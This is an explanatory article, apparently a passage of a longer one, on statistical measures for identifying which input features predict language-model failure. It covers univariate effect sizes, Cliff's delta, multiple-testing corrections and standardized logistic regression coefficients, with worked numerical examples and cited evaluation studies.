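# Finding which input properties predict language model failure: univariate effect sizes, standardized logistic regression coefficients and SHAP values

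## What is being explained when we ask where a language model fails?

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces an answer to a written input. Evaluators usually test one by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, and reporting the share it gets right. That score doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. This average doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem from the set, even when that problem is known to be very easy or very hard.

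One way to learn more is to measure properties of the inputs, such as their length or language, and identify statistically which ones are associated with failure. Three measures used for this are the univariate effect size, the standardized logistic regression coefficient, and the SHAP value. All three start from the same kind of data.

### The data table

The data form a table with one row per item, an item being one input that the model received and someone graded. One column holds the outcome, pass or fail. Every other column holds a feature, which is a measured property of the item (statisticians also say "predictor"). The share of items the model gets wrong is its failure rate. Here are eight invented rows:

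| Item | Outcome | Reasoning steps | Prompt length (words) | Contains a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 2 | 100 | no |
| 2 | pass | 2 | 100 | yes |
| 3 | pass | 2 | 100 | no |
| 4 | fail | 6 | 100 | no |
| 5 | pass | 2 | 300 | no |
| 6 | pass | 6 | 300 | yes |
| 7 | fail | 6 | 300 | yes |
| 8 | pass | 6 | 300 | no |

Yes-or-no features enter the calculations as 1 and 0.

A real table of this kind comes from *BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on 1,000 questions, each about a page image from a business or scientific document. Another language model, GPT-4o, marked every answer right or wrong, and human checkers agreed with 198 of the 200 verdicts they reviewed. The nine features are question length, reference answer length, language (Russian or English), domain (science or business), number of reasoning steps, and four separate features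 for whether the page contains figures, diagrams, equations or code. The table has one outcome column per model, and Chubarova and colleagues analysed each model separately because a property associated with failure in one model may not be in another.

Other studies use different items, features and outcomes. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 369,837 queries and 17 linguistic features, including negation and vague wording, along with counts such as the number of clauses. GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each query, and the query was graded safe if no answer was a hallucination (plausible but false), borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. An item can also be a whole programming task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) has 90 features for each of 500 tasks given to coding agents, including the length of the prompt, the number of files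 modified and the presence of a stack trace (the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes). *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) counts the words, distinct quantities and noun phrases in mathematics questions, and also measures their readability grade and the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree.

Some of these columns are less reliable than others. A word count is exact, but a count of reasoning steps is somebody's estimate of how a task breaks down. Chubarova and colleagues have step counts for only 940 of their 1,000 items and treat them as coarse. Other features, such as the length of the reference answer, can be measured only once somebody knows the answer. Another example is the size of the "gold patch", the known correct fix to a program, which *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) uses to predict whether agents succeed.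 Such features can help explain past failures, but they are unavailable when a new input arrives.

### The failure predictor

A different kind of failure analysis looks for the cause of a single wrong answer in the words of its prompt. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) locate the first token (a word or piece of a word) at which a model's answer went wrong, and find another token that would have corrected it. They then take the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens and divide it among the tokens of the prompt and the model's internal states. This method requires access to the model's internals and produces one explanation per failure. It also requires a clean pair of tokens, which they found for between 17.0% and 40.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

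In feature analysis, the analyst fits a second, much smaller model to the table, without looking inside the language model. This second model, the failure predictor, takes an item's features and returns a probability of failure. Zhou and colleagues call it an assessor. Theirs is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It takes 19 numbers per item, 18 for the demands the item makes (on logical reasoning or scientific knowledge, for instance) and one for how hard the answer is to guess. Fitting and testing it for one language model takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

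Some studies fit a predictive model only to explain it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of language models as graders of student answers, fits "proxy models" that predict grading agreement from 33 properties of the task, the prompt and the grading model. It uses these proxies only for SHAP analysis.

Regression coefficients and SHAP values describe the failure predictor. They describe the language model only as far as the predictor matches the model's failures, and that match can be loose. Chubarova and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each of their 16 models and measured each fit by its ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen failed item as riskier than a randomly chosen passed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their predictors scored about 0.58 to 0.72. A regression on those nine features therefore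 misses much of what separates failures from passes on that benchmark, and a better method of explaining the predictor will not recover it.

### Standard deviations, correlation and log-odds

The eight invented rows are enough to define the terms that the three measures need.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a feature's values from their mean, computed as the square root of the average squared distance. Prompt length has a mean of 200 words, and every prompt is 100 words from that mean, so the standard deviation is 100 words. The number of reasoning steps has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

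Standardizing a feature means subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. A 300-word prompt becomes (300 − 200) / 100 = +1, and an item with two steps becomes (2 − 4) / 2 = −1. This puts words and steps on one scale, so we can compare the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each instead of comparing the effect of one extra word with that of one extra step.

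The correlation between two features measures how closely they rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation. It is the average product of their standardized values. Here the product is +1 in the six rows where length and steps are both high or both low, and −1 in rows 4 and 5, where one is high and the other low, so the correlation is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5.

Odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. The model fails two of the eight items, a failure rate of 25%, so the odds are 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −1.10. A failure rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and higher rates have positive log-odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a regression can add any amount to them without predicting a probability above 1. How much a given increase in log-odds changes the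 probability depends on the starting rate. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a failure rate of 25% to about 48%, but a rate of 90% only to about 96%.

### Three measures and a running example

The univariate effect size is the mean of a feature among failed items minus its mean among passed items, measured in standard deviations. Calculating it requires only the table, not a failure predictor, and it does not account for the other features.

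Logistic regression predicts failure by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results to get the log-odds of failure. When the features are standardized, each weight is a standardized coefficient, which is the change in log-odds when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features in the regression stay fixed.

A SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) value is the share of one prediction credited to one feature. It is the average of the feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Features are ranked by their mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of these values over all items.

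A positive univariate effect size, standardized logistic regression coefficient or SHAP value means that failure is more likely. Mean absolute SHAP has no sign. Chubarova and colleagues modelled correctness instead of failure, so a positive sign in their results means that failure is less likely.

The comparison of the measures uses one example throughout. Feature A is the number of reasoning steps, with a univariate effect size of 0.5, and feature B is prompt length, with an effect size of 0.4. If the standard deviations are 2 steps and 100 words, as in the invented rows, failed items need on average one more step than passed items and are 40 words longer. The correlation between A and B can differ between benchmarks. Long prompts may need no more steps than short ones on one benchmark, while the two features are almost perfectly correlated on another. The regression coefficients change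 with this correlation even when the univariate effect sizes stay the same.

### Three purposes

The measure an evaluator needs depends on how they will use the answer. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which is predicting what would happen if the world were different. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) warns that analysts often assume a model that explains well must also predict well. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats these tasks as mathematically distinct problems, so success at one does not establish success at another. Similarly, an evaluator with a table of failures may want to flag risky inputs, describe which features matter when the others are held fixed, or find what to change to reduce failures.

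To flag likely failures, an evaluator can use any feature that correlates with failure, whatever the reason for the correlation. A feature's univariate effect size gives a first estimate of how well it would predict failure by itself. With several features, the evaluator uses the predictor's estimated probability of failure and checks its accuracy on items the predictor has not seen. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) cites earlier work that used a small model to reject almost half of the failure cases before running much larger language models. The features must be available in advance, which rules out the length of a reference answer. Features that meet this condition can still predict failure well. The random forest of Zhou and colleagues predicted failures better than an eight-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the raw text of the items, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

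Describing what matters requires comparing items that are otherwise alike, which is the purpose of the regression coefficient. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compares the questions that 24 models answered rightly and wrongly. The wrongly answered questions were significantly longer, though for most models by only one to three words. But the benchmark mixes several tasks, whose average question length ranges from 14 words to almost 55. A hard task with long questions would produce the same result even if length made no difference within any task, and the paper itself notes that its result disregards task type.

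The distortion can also make a gap look smaller. On BEAR-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro fails 29.8% of the Russian questions and 17.0% of the English ones. It also fails more often on questions about scientific documents (29.9%) than on those about business documents (20.5%), and business documents account for 57% of the Russian questions but 47% of the English ones. Because the Russian questions have the easier mix of documents, the gap between the languages would probably be somewhat wider if the mix were the same.

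None of the three measures is enough to decide what to change. Hernán and colleagues point out that a past hospital stay helps predict which heart patients will die, but that is no reason to stop admitting patients. Similarly, Watson and colleagues found that queries that can be answered from the information given carry much less risk, but these queries differ so much from the others in their remaining features that few fair comparisons exist. Watson and colleagues warn that such features "cannot be treated as causal toggles".

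The direct test is to edit the questions and run the model again. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose properties that make questions hard, such as keeping track of four or more separate quantities. They then had questions rewritten to add or remove one property at a time, and gave both versions to a panel of smaller models. Edits meant to make questions harder raised the average failure rate by 15 percentage points on school mathematics and 24 on logic puzzles. Edits meant to make them easier lowered it by 32 and 29 points, respectively. Between 71% and 92% of the edits moved accuracy in the expected direction.

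This is much stronger evidence than a coefficient, but an edit rarely changes only one thing. One published example adds a fourth kind of clothing to a shopping problem that had three. The new version needs another step of arithmetic, but it is also six words longer. To distinguish feature A from feature B this way, an evaluator would also need a set of edits that add words without adding steps.

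## What does a univariate effect size tell us?

A feature's univariate effect size is its mean among failed items minus its mean among passed items, after standardizing the feature over all items.

In the eight invented rows, both failed items need six reasoning steps, a standardized value of +1. Four of the passed items need two steps (−1) and the other two need six (+1), so the passed mean is −0.33. The effect size for steps is therefore 1 − (−0.33) = 1.33. For prompt length it is 0, because failed and passed prompts both average 200 words. Yes-or-no features work the same way. One of the two failed items and two of the six passed items contain a figure, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations.

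### Total and within-group standard deviations

Psychologists and medical researchers usually report a similar measure, Cohen's d. It divides the same difference between means by the within-group standard deviation, which is the typical distance of an item from the mean of its own group (failed or passed). When the two means differ, items are typically closer to their own group's mean than to the overall mean, so d is larger.

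The two versions convert exactly. Write p for the failure rate, and recall that the variance is the square of the standard deviation. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, prove that

total variance = within-group variance + p(1 − p) × (difference between means)².

Dividing both sides by the within-group variance turns the right-hand side into 1 + p(1 − p)d², which gives

effect size in total standard deviations = d / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²).

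For reasoning steps in the eight rows, d is 1.63 and p is 0.25, so the formula gives 1.33. The two values differ this much only because the effect is so large. A d of 0.5 becomes 0.49 when half the items fail and stays at 0.50, to two decimals, when 5% do. For any one model, both versions rank the features in the same order, since p is the same for every feature. But the version that uses the total standard deviation can't exceed 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a failure rate of 50%, while d has no upper limit. Analysts who report large effects should therefore say which standard deviation they used.

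### Probabilities and correlations

An effect size is easier to picture as the probability that a random failed item has a higher value of the feature than a random passed item. According to Ruscio and Gera (2013), McGraw and Wong proposed this measure for comparing two groups in 1992. If the feature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with equal spread in both groups, the probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For d = 0.5, a difference of half a standard deviation, it is about 0.64, so the passed item has the higher value in about 36% of pairs.

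This is also the ROC-AUC of a failure predictor that uses only that feature. A single feature with d = 0.5 would therefore predict failure better than Chubarova and colleagues' weakest nine-feature regression, which had a ROC-AUC of about 0.58.

In *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) tested the conversion formula on data from 9,298 patients hospitalized with heart attacks. Age alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759, and the formula gave 0.760. In their simulations, the formula also worked well for moderate effects and was least accurate for features with a long right tail.

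Another common scale is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the feature and an outcome column coded 1 for fail and 0 for pass. McGrath and Meyer give the conversion as r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p))). Unlike d and the probability, r depends on the failure rate:

| Failure rate | d | Effect size in total SDs | Probability that the failed item is higher | Point-biserial correlation |
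|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Suppose one model fails half the items of a benchmark, a stronger model fails 5%, and d for the number of reasoning steps is 0.5 for both. The correlations are 0.24 and 0.11, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that extra steps separate failures from passes much less sharply for the stronger model. The same correlation can also correspond to different values of d. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d*, shows that a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.52 when the groups are equal in size, but 1.18 when they split 95 to 5. Tutorials and software often convert r to d with a shortcut that assumes equal groups, which understates effects for models that rarely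 fail. Correlations with failure are comparable across models with different failure rates only after they are converted to d using the actual rates.

Still, McGrath and Meyer argue that r's sensitivity to the base rate is appropriate when the question is how well a feature predicts in practice. Suppose an evaluator flags every item more than one standard deviation above the mean of the passed items. With d = 0.5 and normal distributions, this flags 31% of failures and 16% of passes, whatever the failure rate. About 66% of the flagged items are failures if half of all items fail, but only about 9% are if 5% of items fail. The feature separates the groups equally well in both cases, but flagging is far less useful in the second.

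### Effect sizes and z-statistics

The phrase "z-score effect size" is ambiguous. Statisticians call standardized values z-scores, so it can mean a difference between mean z-scores, which is the univariate effect size. But people also use "z-score" for the z-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error). A z-statistic measures how strong the evidence is that the difference isn't zero, and it grows with the number of items. From the formula that McGrath and Meyer give for the closely related t-statistic, in a large sample of N items

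z ≈ d × √(N × p(1 − p)).

If half the items fail, d = 0.5 gives a z of 5 for 400 items and 50 for 40,000. The failed and passed items are equally far apart in both samples, but the larger sample estimates the difference more precisely. An approximate 95% confidence interval for d runs from 0.30 to 0.70 with 400 items and from 0.48 to 0.52 with 40,000. Rare failures weaken the evidence. If only 20 of the 400 items fail, z falls to about 2.2 and the interval widens to 0.05 to 0.95. At that failure rate, a z of 5 would require about five times as many items.

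In a big enough table, even trivial differences have large z-statistics. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* has 36,615 tasks in its training data, and across the whole dataset agents succeeded in at least half of their runs on 61.7% of tasks. With that many tasks and that failure rate, a feature with d = 0.05 would have a z of about 4.7 and a p-value of roughly three in a million, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no relation to failure. Yet a randomly chosen failed task would have a higher value on that feature than a randomly chosen passed one only 51% of the time.

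Ranking features by z or p-value therefore ranks them by strength of evidence. This may do no harm within one complete table, because N and p are the same for every feature and the formula above then gives the same order as d. The orders can differ when some features have missing values, as the step counts on BEAR-Bench do, or when the list combines results from several models or benchmarks.

It helps to report both the effect size and the p-value. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) does this for 625 pairs of reworded questions. Each pair contains a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, which the model had answered correctly in its original form. One measure of the rewrite's effect inside the model was higher for the failed rewrite in 68.0% of pairs, and another in 77.8%. The p-values from the accompanying regressions were about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶. The p-values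 alone show that chance is a poor explanation for either result, but not that the weaker measure was higher for the successful rewrite in almost a third of pairs.

### The link to logistic regression

With a single feature, the effect size and the logistic regression coefficient carry nearly the same information. Suppose the feature is normally distributed among both failed and passed items, with the same standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of failure for an item with value x equal the overall log-odds of failure plus the logarithm of the ratio of the density of x among failed items to its density among passed items. Because the standard deviations are equal, the squared terms in that logarithm cancel, so the log-odds are linear in x. The slope is the difference between the means divided by σ², the result that Austin and Steyerberg use. Multiplying by σ gives the slope per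 within-group standard deviation, which is the difference between the means divided by σ, or d.

So when d = 0.5, a rise of one within-group standard deviation adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.65. If the failure rate starts at 25%, this raises it to about 35%. The failure rate affects only the height of the line, so d and the slope don't depend on it, though r does. If we standardize by the total standard deviation instead, the slope is slightly larger than d, about 0.52 when half the items fail.

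### Relations that a difference in means misses

The equal-width assumption matters because a feature can be strongly related to failure even when the two means are equal. A model might fail on very short prompts that leave out necessary information and on very long ones that make it hard to find. Failed prompts would then be unusually short or long, but their average length would be close to that of passed prompts.

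In one simulation in *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) drew two equally large groups from normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the wider group were the failed items, d would be 0, even though the failure rate would rise from about 17% at the mean to 94% three units away in either direction. Plotting the failure rate against the feature would reveal this U shape. Perugini and colleagues also measured how much the two distributions overlap, which detects differences in shape as well as in means.

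A property's effect can also depend on the kind of item, which statisticians call an interaction, and opposite effects can cancel. If long prompts raise the failure rate in English and lower it by the same amount in Russian, the effect size for length over both languages may be near zero. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) fitted one-feature regressions separately in each of ten languages, partly to avoid the problems of correlated features. The features were properties of the models' written reasoning rather than of the questions. Most were associated with correct answers, but some of these associations reversed in certain languages. An evaluator who suspects an interaction can calculate the effect size separately for each group.

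### Skewed features and Cliff's delta

Means and standard deviations are sensitive to extreme values, and word counts often have a few. If five passed prompts have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and five failed ones have 150, 250, 350, 450 and 550, the effect size is 0.35. Adding a pasted log of 5,000 words to the longest failed prompt would raise the effect size to 0.66.

Cliff's delta avoids this by using only the order of the values. The analyst compares every failed item with every passed item, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the failed item is lower from the share in which it is higher. The result runs from −1 to +1. In the example it is 0.2, since the failed prompt is longer in 15 of the 25 pairs and shorter in 10, and the pasted log doesn't change it. If ties count as half, Cliff's delta is twice the probability from the previous scale, minus 1. Smithson notes in *The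 Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve* that this probability is robust to outliers and stays the same under any transformation that preserves order. Replacing the word count with its logarithm would therefore change d but not Cliff's delta.

Verbal labels do not carry over between the scales. A d of 0.5 is "medium" by Cohen's convention. With normal distributions, it corresponds to a Cliff's delta of 0.28, which is "small" by the cutoffs in Torchiano's software package (0.147 for small, 0.33 for medium and 0.474 for large).

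Features that are zero for most items cause a related problem. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, 300 sentences to complete with the name of the person receiving an object, and it failed on 61. They compared failed and passed prompts on 24,576 features of the model's internal activity. The largest d was 2.93, or about 1.9 total standard deviations. If that feature were normally distributed in each group, a failed prompt would have a higher value than a passed one 98% of the time. But the feature was active for only 42 of the 61 failed prompts and 3 of the 239 passed ones. Its actual AUC was 0.839, which corresponds to a Cliff's delta of about 0.68.

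The feature was in effect a yes-or-no column, active almost only when the object was "the keys". The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts with those words and 19 of the other 255. For a yes-or-no feature, Cliff's delta is the share of failed prompts that have the feature minus the share of passed prompts that have it.

Cliff's delta is also small when a property is rare, even if the model fails every item that has it. Suppose 1% of items contain a stack trace, the model fails all of them, and its overall failure rate is 25%. Then 4% of failed items and no passed items have the property. Cliff's delta is 0.04, "negligible" by the usual cutoffs, and the univariate effect size is 0.40, the same as for prompt length in the running example. A reader can't tell from either number that the model failed every item with a stack trace. For yes-or-no features, the failure rates with and without the property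 are clearer, here 100% and about 24%.

### False positives when screening many features

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested 24,576 features. If none were related to failure, about 1,229 would still be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Smaller studies have the same problem. Testing nine features separately for each of 16 models makes 144 tests, and about seven false positives would be expected if no feature were related to failure.

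Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive. With m features and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The features before that one are declared significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the features declared significant. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the features with the k smallest p-values significant.

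Suppose five features have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.600. Holm's limits for the first three are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so only the first two features are significant, and the procedure stops at the third. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening whose results will be tested again. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm because they meant to interpret each significant feature by hand, and a false positive can be given a convincing but wrong explanation.

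Corrections of this kind change which results count as significant but not the effect sizes, so it makes sense to show significance and effect size together. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers*, compared weak and strong student essays on scores from automatic graders. They plotted each score's Cliff's delta horizontally and its p-value vertically, with a line for the Benjamini–Hochberg limit. By their formula, a positive delta means a higher score among strong essays, but they describe it as the reverse, so it is worth checking the sign of a reported delta against its formula.

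Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't show whether many significant features reflect the same underlying property. In the GPT-2 data, 146 features passed Holm's test. After Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the 45 prompts about keys, five did, though with just 19 failures left, there was also much less evidence. The high failure rate on "the keys" was a more reliable finding than which feature ranked first. It persisted when they regenerated the prompts with other random seeds, but the original top feature came first in only one of five runs. Switching that feature off inside the model also didn't fix the failures.

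### Stability when the feature set changes

A univariate effect size depends only on one feature and the outcome, so adding or removing other features never changes it. In the running example, prompt length has an effect size of 0.4 whether the analyst measured two features or ninety. Two teams that recorded different properties of the same items can compare their results for any property they share, if the model's outcomes are the same.

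The effect size also depends on which items the benchmark contains. If each extra reasoning step adds 0.25 to the log-odds of failure on two benchmarks, then under the normal model d is 0.5 on the one where step counts have a within-group standard deviation of 2, and 1.0 on the one where it is 4. The second effect size is larger only because the step counts vary more.

Stability also comes at a cost: the 0.4 for length includes the effect of any extra steps that long prompts tend to need.

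## What does a standardized logistic regression coefficient tell us?

Unlike a univariate effect size, a standardized logistic regression coefficient holds the other features fixed, so it can compare long prompts with short ones that need the same number of steps. But its value depends on which other features the analyst includes.

### The logistic model

For an item with features x₁ to xₖ and a probability of failure p, the model is

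log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ.

The software chooses the b's that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. No formula gives these values directly, so the software adjusts them step by step until the fit stops improving.

Suppose that steps and length are uncorrelated in the running example and that the fitted equation, with both features standardized, is

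log-odds of failure = −1.10 + 0.5 × steps + 0.4 × length.

When the features are uncorrelated, the coefficients are close to the univariate effect sizes. An item with an average number of steps and average length has log-odds of failure of −1.10, or a 25% probability. An item with six steps and 300 words is one standard deviation above the mean on both features, so its log-odds are −0.20 and its failure probability is 45%.

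Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which one more standard deviation of the feature multiplies the odds of failure. For steps it is 1.65, which changes different failure rates as follows:

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Rise in percentage points | New rate divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 | 1.60 |
| 25% | 35.5% | 10.5 | 1.42 |
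| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 1.04 |

An odds ratio of 1.65 means roughly "65% more likely to fail" only when failures are rare. Multiplying the coefficient by p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability of failure, gives a quick estimate of the change in probability. For a coefficient of 0.5 and a starting probability of 25%, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 9 percentage points, while the true change is 10.5.

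Ordinal logistic regression handles outcomes with more than two ordered grades. Watson and colleagues used it for queries graded safe, borderline or risky. In their model, a positive coefficient means a higher risk of hallucination.

### Ways of standardizing

Without standardization, the coefficients in this example would be 0.25 per step and 0.004 per word. Multiplying each by its feature's standard deviation (2 steps and 100 words) gives the standardized coefficients, 0.5 and 0.4.

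The coefficients can also be divided by a standard deviation for the outcome. One way to derive the logistic model is to assume that each item has a hidden propensity to fail, equal to its predicted log-odds plus random noise, and fails when this propensity is above zero. The noise has a fixed variance of π²/3, about 3.29. In the example, the variance of the propensity is 0.5² + 0.4² + 3.29 = 3.70, so its standard deviation is 1.92. Dividing the coefficients by 1.92 gives "fully standardized" coefficients of 0.26 for steps and 0.21 for length. SAS, a statistics package, divides by the standard deviation of the noise alone (1.81), which gives 0.28 for steps.

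All these versions rank the features identically, because they divide every coefficient by the same number. Williams notes in *Standardized Coefficients in Logistic Regression* that standardizing the features alone is enough to compare them. But a reader who sees "standardized coefficient: 0.28" needs to know which version it is.

Menard (2004), in *Six Approaches to Calculating Standardized Logistic Regression Coefficients*, judged one approach the "least attractive", although it was the one that software most readily offered. It divides the unstandardized coefficient by its standard error, which makes it a z-statistic. For modest effects,

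z ≈ standardized coefficient × √(N × p(1 − p) × (1 − R²)),

where p is now the overall failure rate and R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. With 400 items, half of them failures, a coefficient of 0.5 has a z of 5 if the feature is unrelated to the others, but 2.5 if they predict 75% of its variance. The z-statistic therefore depends on the overlap between features as well as on the number of items.

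Extreme values distort standardized coefficients too. In the earlier example of ten prompts, the pasted 5,000-word log would raise the standard deviation of length from 144 words to about 1,580. In *Standardized Logistic Regression coefficients*, a question to a statistics mailing list, Lamprianou (2010) quotes the statistician Frank Harrell as saying that standardized logistic coefficients have "terrible properties". Harrell recommended odds ratios for the interquartile range, which compare an item at a feature's 75th percentile with one at its 25th. The pasted log would not change either percentile.

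### Yes-or-no features

If a share q of items have some property, the 0/1 column that records it has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). Suppose the property adds 1.0 to an item's log-odds of failure, enough to raise a 25% failure rate to 48%. After standardization, this same effect has a coefficient of 0.50 if half the items have the property, 0.30 if 10% do, and 0.07 if 0.5% do.

*Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) proposes leaving yes-or-no features as 0 and 1 and dividing numeric features by twice their standard deviation, because a property shared by half the items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from "no" to "yes" is a change of two standard deviations. Under this rule, the coefficient for steps compares an item with six steps to one with two. It becomes 1.0, equal to the coefficient for the yes-or-no property, and both comparisons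 are easy to picture.

The rule fits less well when a property is rare. Gelman points out that two standard deviations come to only 0.6 for a 90/10 split, and that a full comparison of "no" with "yes" could overstate the importance of a rare group, though whether it does depends on the purpose. In a benchmark of 10,000 items with a baseline failure rate of 25%, the property above would add about 11 failures if 0.5% of items had it and about 1,100 if half did. An evaluator deciding whether to trust the model on one such item needs the unstandardized coefficient of 1.0. Explaining the benchmark's failures also requires knowing how common the property is. Reporting the unstandardized coefficient and the prevalence serves both purposes.

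### Dependence on the sample

A standardized coefficient is a raw coefficient multiplied by a standard deviation, so, like a univariate effect size, it changes when the spread of the feature changes. Epidemiologists have long raised this objection. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) rejected standardized coefficients as measures of effect in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*.

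The distortion can reverse a comparison between populations. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* simulates a feature with a raw coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 9 in one population, and a raw coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 in another. Multiplying each coefficient by its standard deviation gives 9 and 8, so the relation looks stronger in the first population, where it is actually weaker. The simulation uses ordinary linear regression, but the arithmetic is the same for log-odds.

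The spread often depends on how someone chose the sample. The same article describes two heart-disease studies, one analysing people aged 40 to 59 and the other mostly people aged 60 to 75. Cholesterol varies with age, so its standard deviation may differ between the studies. A benchmark designer who discards the easiest questions may also narrow the spread of step counts, which lowers the standardized coefficient for step count even if each step matters just as much. Comparisons between benchmarks should therefore use the coefficient per step. This problem doesn't arise when several models answer the same items, because the standard deviations are then identical.

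Correlation between features adds a subtler mismatch, which Gelman credits to Bring (1994). A standardized coefficient describes a one-standard-deviation change in one feature with the others held fixed, but that standard deviation is calculated across prompts whose other features vary. If steps and length have a correlation of 0.9 and step counts have a standard deviation of 2 over the whole benchmark, the standard deviation among prompts of the same length is only about 0.87. The coefficient for steps then describes a two-step difference that is rare among prompts of the same length.

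### Why coefficients change when an unrelated feature enters

In linear regression, adding a feature that is uncorrelated with the others leaves their coefficients alone. Logistic regression doesn't have this property. Suppose a figure on the page adds exactly 1.0 to the log-odds of failure for both business and scientific documents, scientific documents are harder, and figures are equally common in both. With equally many documents of each type, the failure rates could be:

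| | Business | Science | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| Figure | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23 | 15 | 19 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The coefficient for figures is 1.0 in a regression that includes document type and 0.8 in one that leaves it out, even though document type and figures are uncorrelated. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because it can change in this way. According to *Making apples from oranges*, it would change in the same way in an ideal randomized trial of any size.

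Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, explains the change through the hidden propensity. Leaving out a feature adds its contribution to the noise, but the logistic model always assumes a noise variance of 3.29. The fitted model keeps the noise at that size by shrinking everything else. If the omitted feature is uncorrelated with the rest and its contribution to the log-odds has a standard deviation of s, then

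coefficient without it ≈ coefficient with it × √(3.29 / (3.29 + s²)).

By the formula, a coefficient of 1.0 shrinks to about 0.67 when s is 2. This somewhat understates the shrinkage, because the combined noise no longer follows a logistic distribution. Mood found an average of 0.61 across 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each. When s is 1, the formula gives 0.88 and the simulations gave 0.84.

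No evaluator measures everything that makes an item hard, so real coefficients are probably all somewhat too small in this sense. As Mood notes, the ranking of features within one regression still holds if the omitted features are unrelated to the included ones. Comparisons between regressions are less reliable. On BEAR-Bench, for instance, the nine features predicted some models' failures much better than others', so a larger coefficient for one model could mean that the feature affects its failures more, or only that its failures contain less unexplained variation.

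Comparing a model with few features to one with many has the same weakness. Analysts often measure confounding by how much a coefficient changes when they add other features, a practice that *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* examines. Adding features can make a coefficient grow through rescaling alone. Rescaling never moves a coefficient toward zero, so if a coefficient shrinks, its feature must overlap with one of the new ones.

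### Average marginal effects

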